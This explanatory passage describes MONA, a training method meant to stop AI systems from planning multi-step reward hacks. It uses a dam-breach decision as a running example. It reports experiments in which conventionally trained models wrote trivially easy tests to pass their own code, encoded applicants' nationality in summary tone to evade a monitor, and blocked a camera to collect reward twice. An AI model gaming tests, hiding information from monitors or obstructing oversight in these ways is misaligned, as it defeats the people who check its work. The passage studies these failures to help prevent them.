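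Ordinary training gives each action credit for the rewards that follow later. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be, without seeing its results. A system therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that would earn reward later, unless the overseer thinks the preparation looks useful in itself. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

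MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, earning rewards for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

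In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from the summaries alone. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality, but a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, which the monitor didn't detect. For example, it described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than the identical finances of a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without using that information.

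The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the released data from a version with a neural network, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

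Approval provides this protection only if it reflects what looks good to the overseer beforehand, not the results the action achieves. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made after reading the summary. The first model soon learned to influence the second through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned.

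Good approval is also hard to produce automatically. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid experiment with approval from simple trained models. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared to 99.9% with ideal approval. Heath used about 1,500 training steps instead of roughly a million, and ran most versions just once. The agent may have avoided hacking only because it had hardly learned to do anything.

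Even when MONA works as intended, it can prevent an AI from learning good actions. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move beforehand, so MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

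For the dam, the cost of the stricter rule depends on whether there is a good smaller step. Engineers know that less water means less pressure on the dam, so they could approve lowering the water as a precaution without understanding the 60%. If the forecast is certainly sound, lowering the water costs $2.5 billion more on average than breaching. At a t of 93%, the difference is $1.6 billion, and at 75% the rule costs nothing, because lowering the water is already the cheapest option. If the government could only breach the dam or do nothing, refusing to breach would cost $5 billion on average when the forecast is sound. A government might still reasonably pay that if it thought a large hidden harm was possible.

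The rule can be more or less strict. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases, overseers need only see why the action would help. The engineers could then approve a breach they would never have thought of, if the system explained it well enough for them to see its merits. But an explanation also gives the system a chance to persuade them of something false.

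MONA doesn't prevent harm from a single action that the overseer wrongly judges to be good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step well below a size that could do unacceptable damage. Breaching the dam is one very large step, so the engineers should divide the plan where they can, for example by lowering the water a few metres at a time and measuring how the dam responds.

The engineers should also be careful about leaving the approval to a better forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if overseers ask a prediction market whether an action will succeed, traders might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the system would earn it by cheating. Similarly, if the engineers approve the breach only because five accurate models predict it will work, they haven't judged its merits for themselves.
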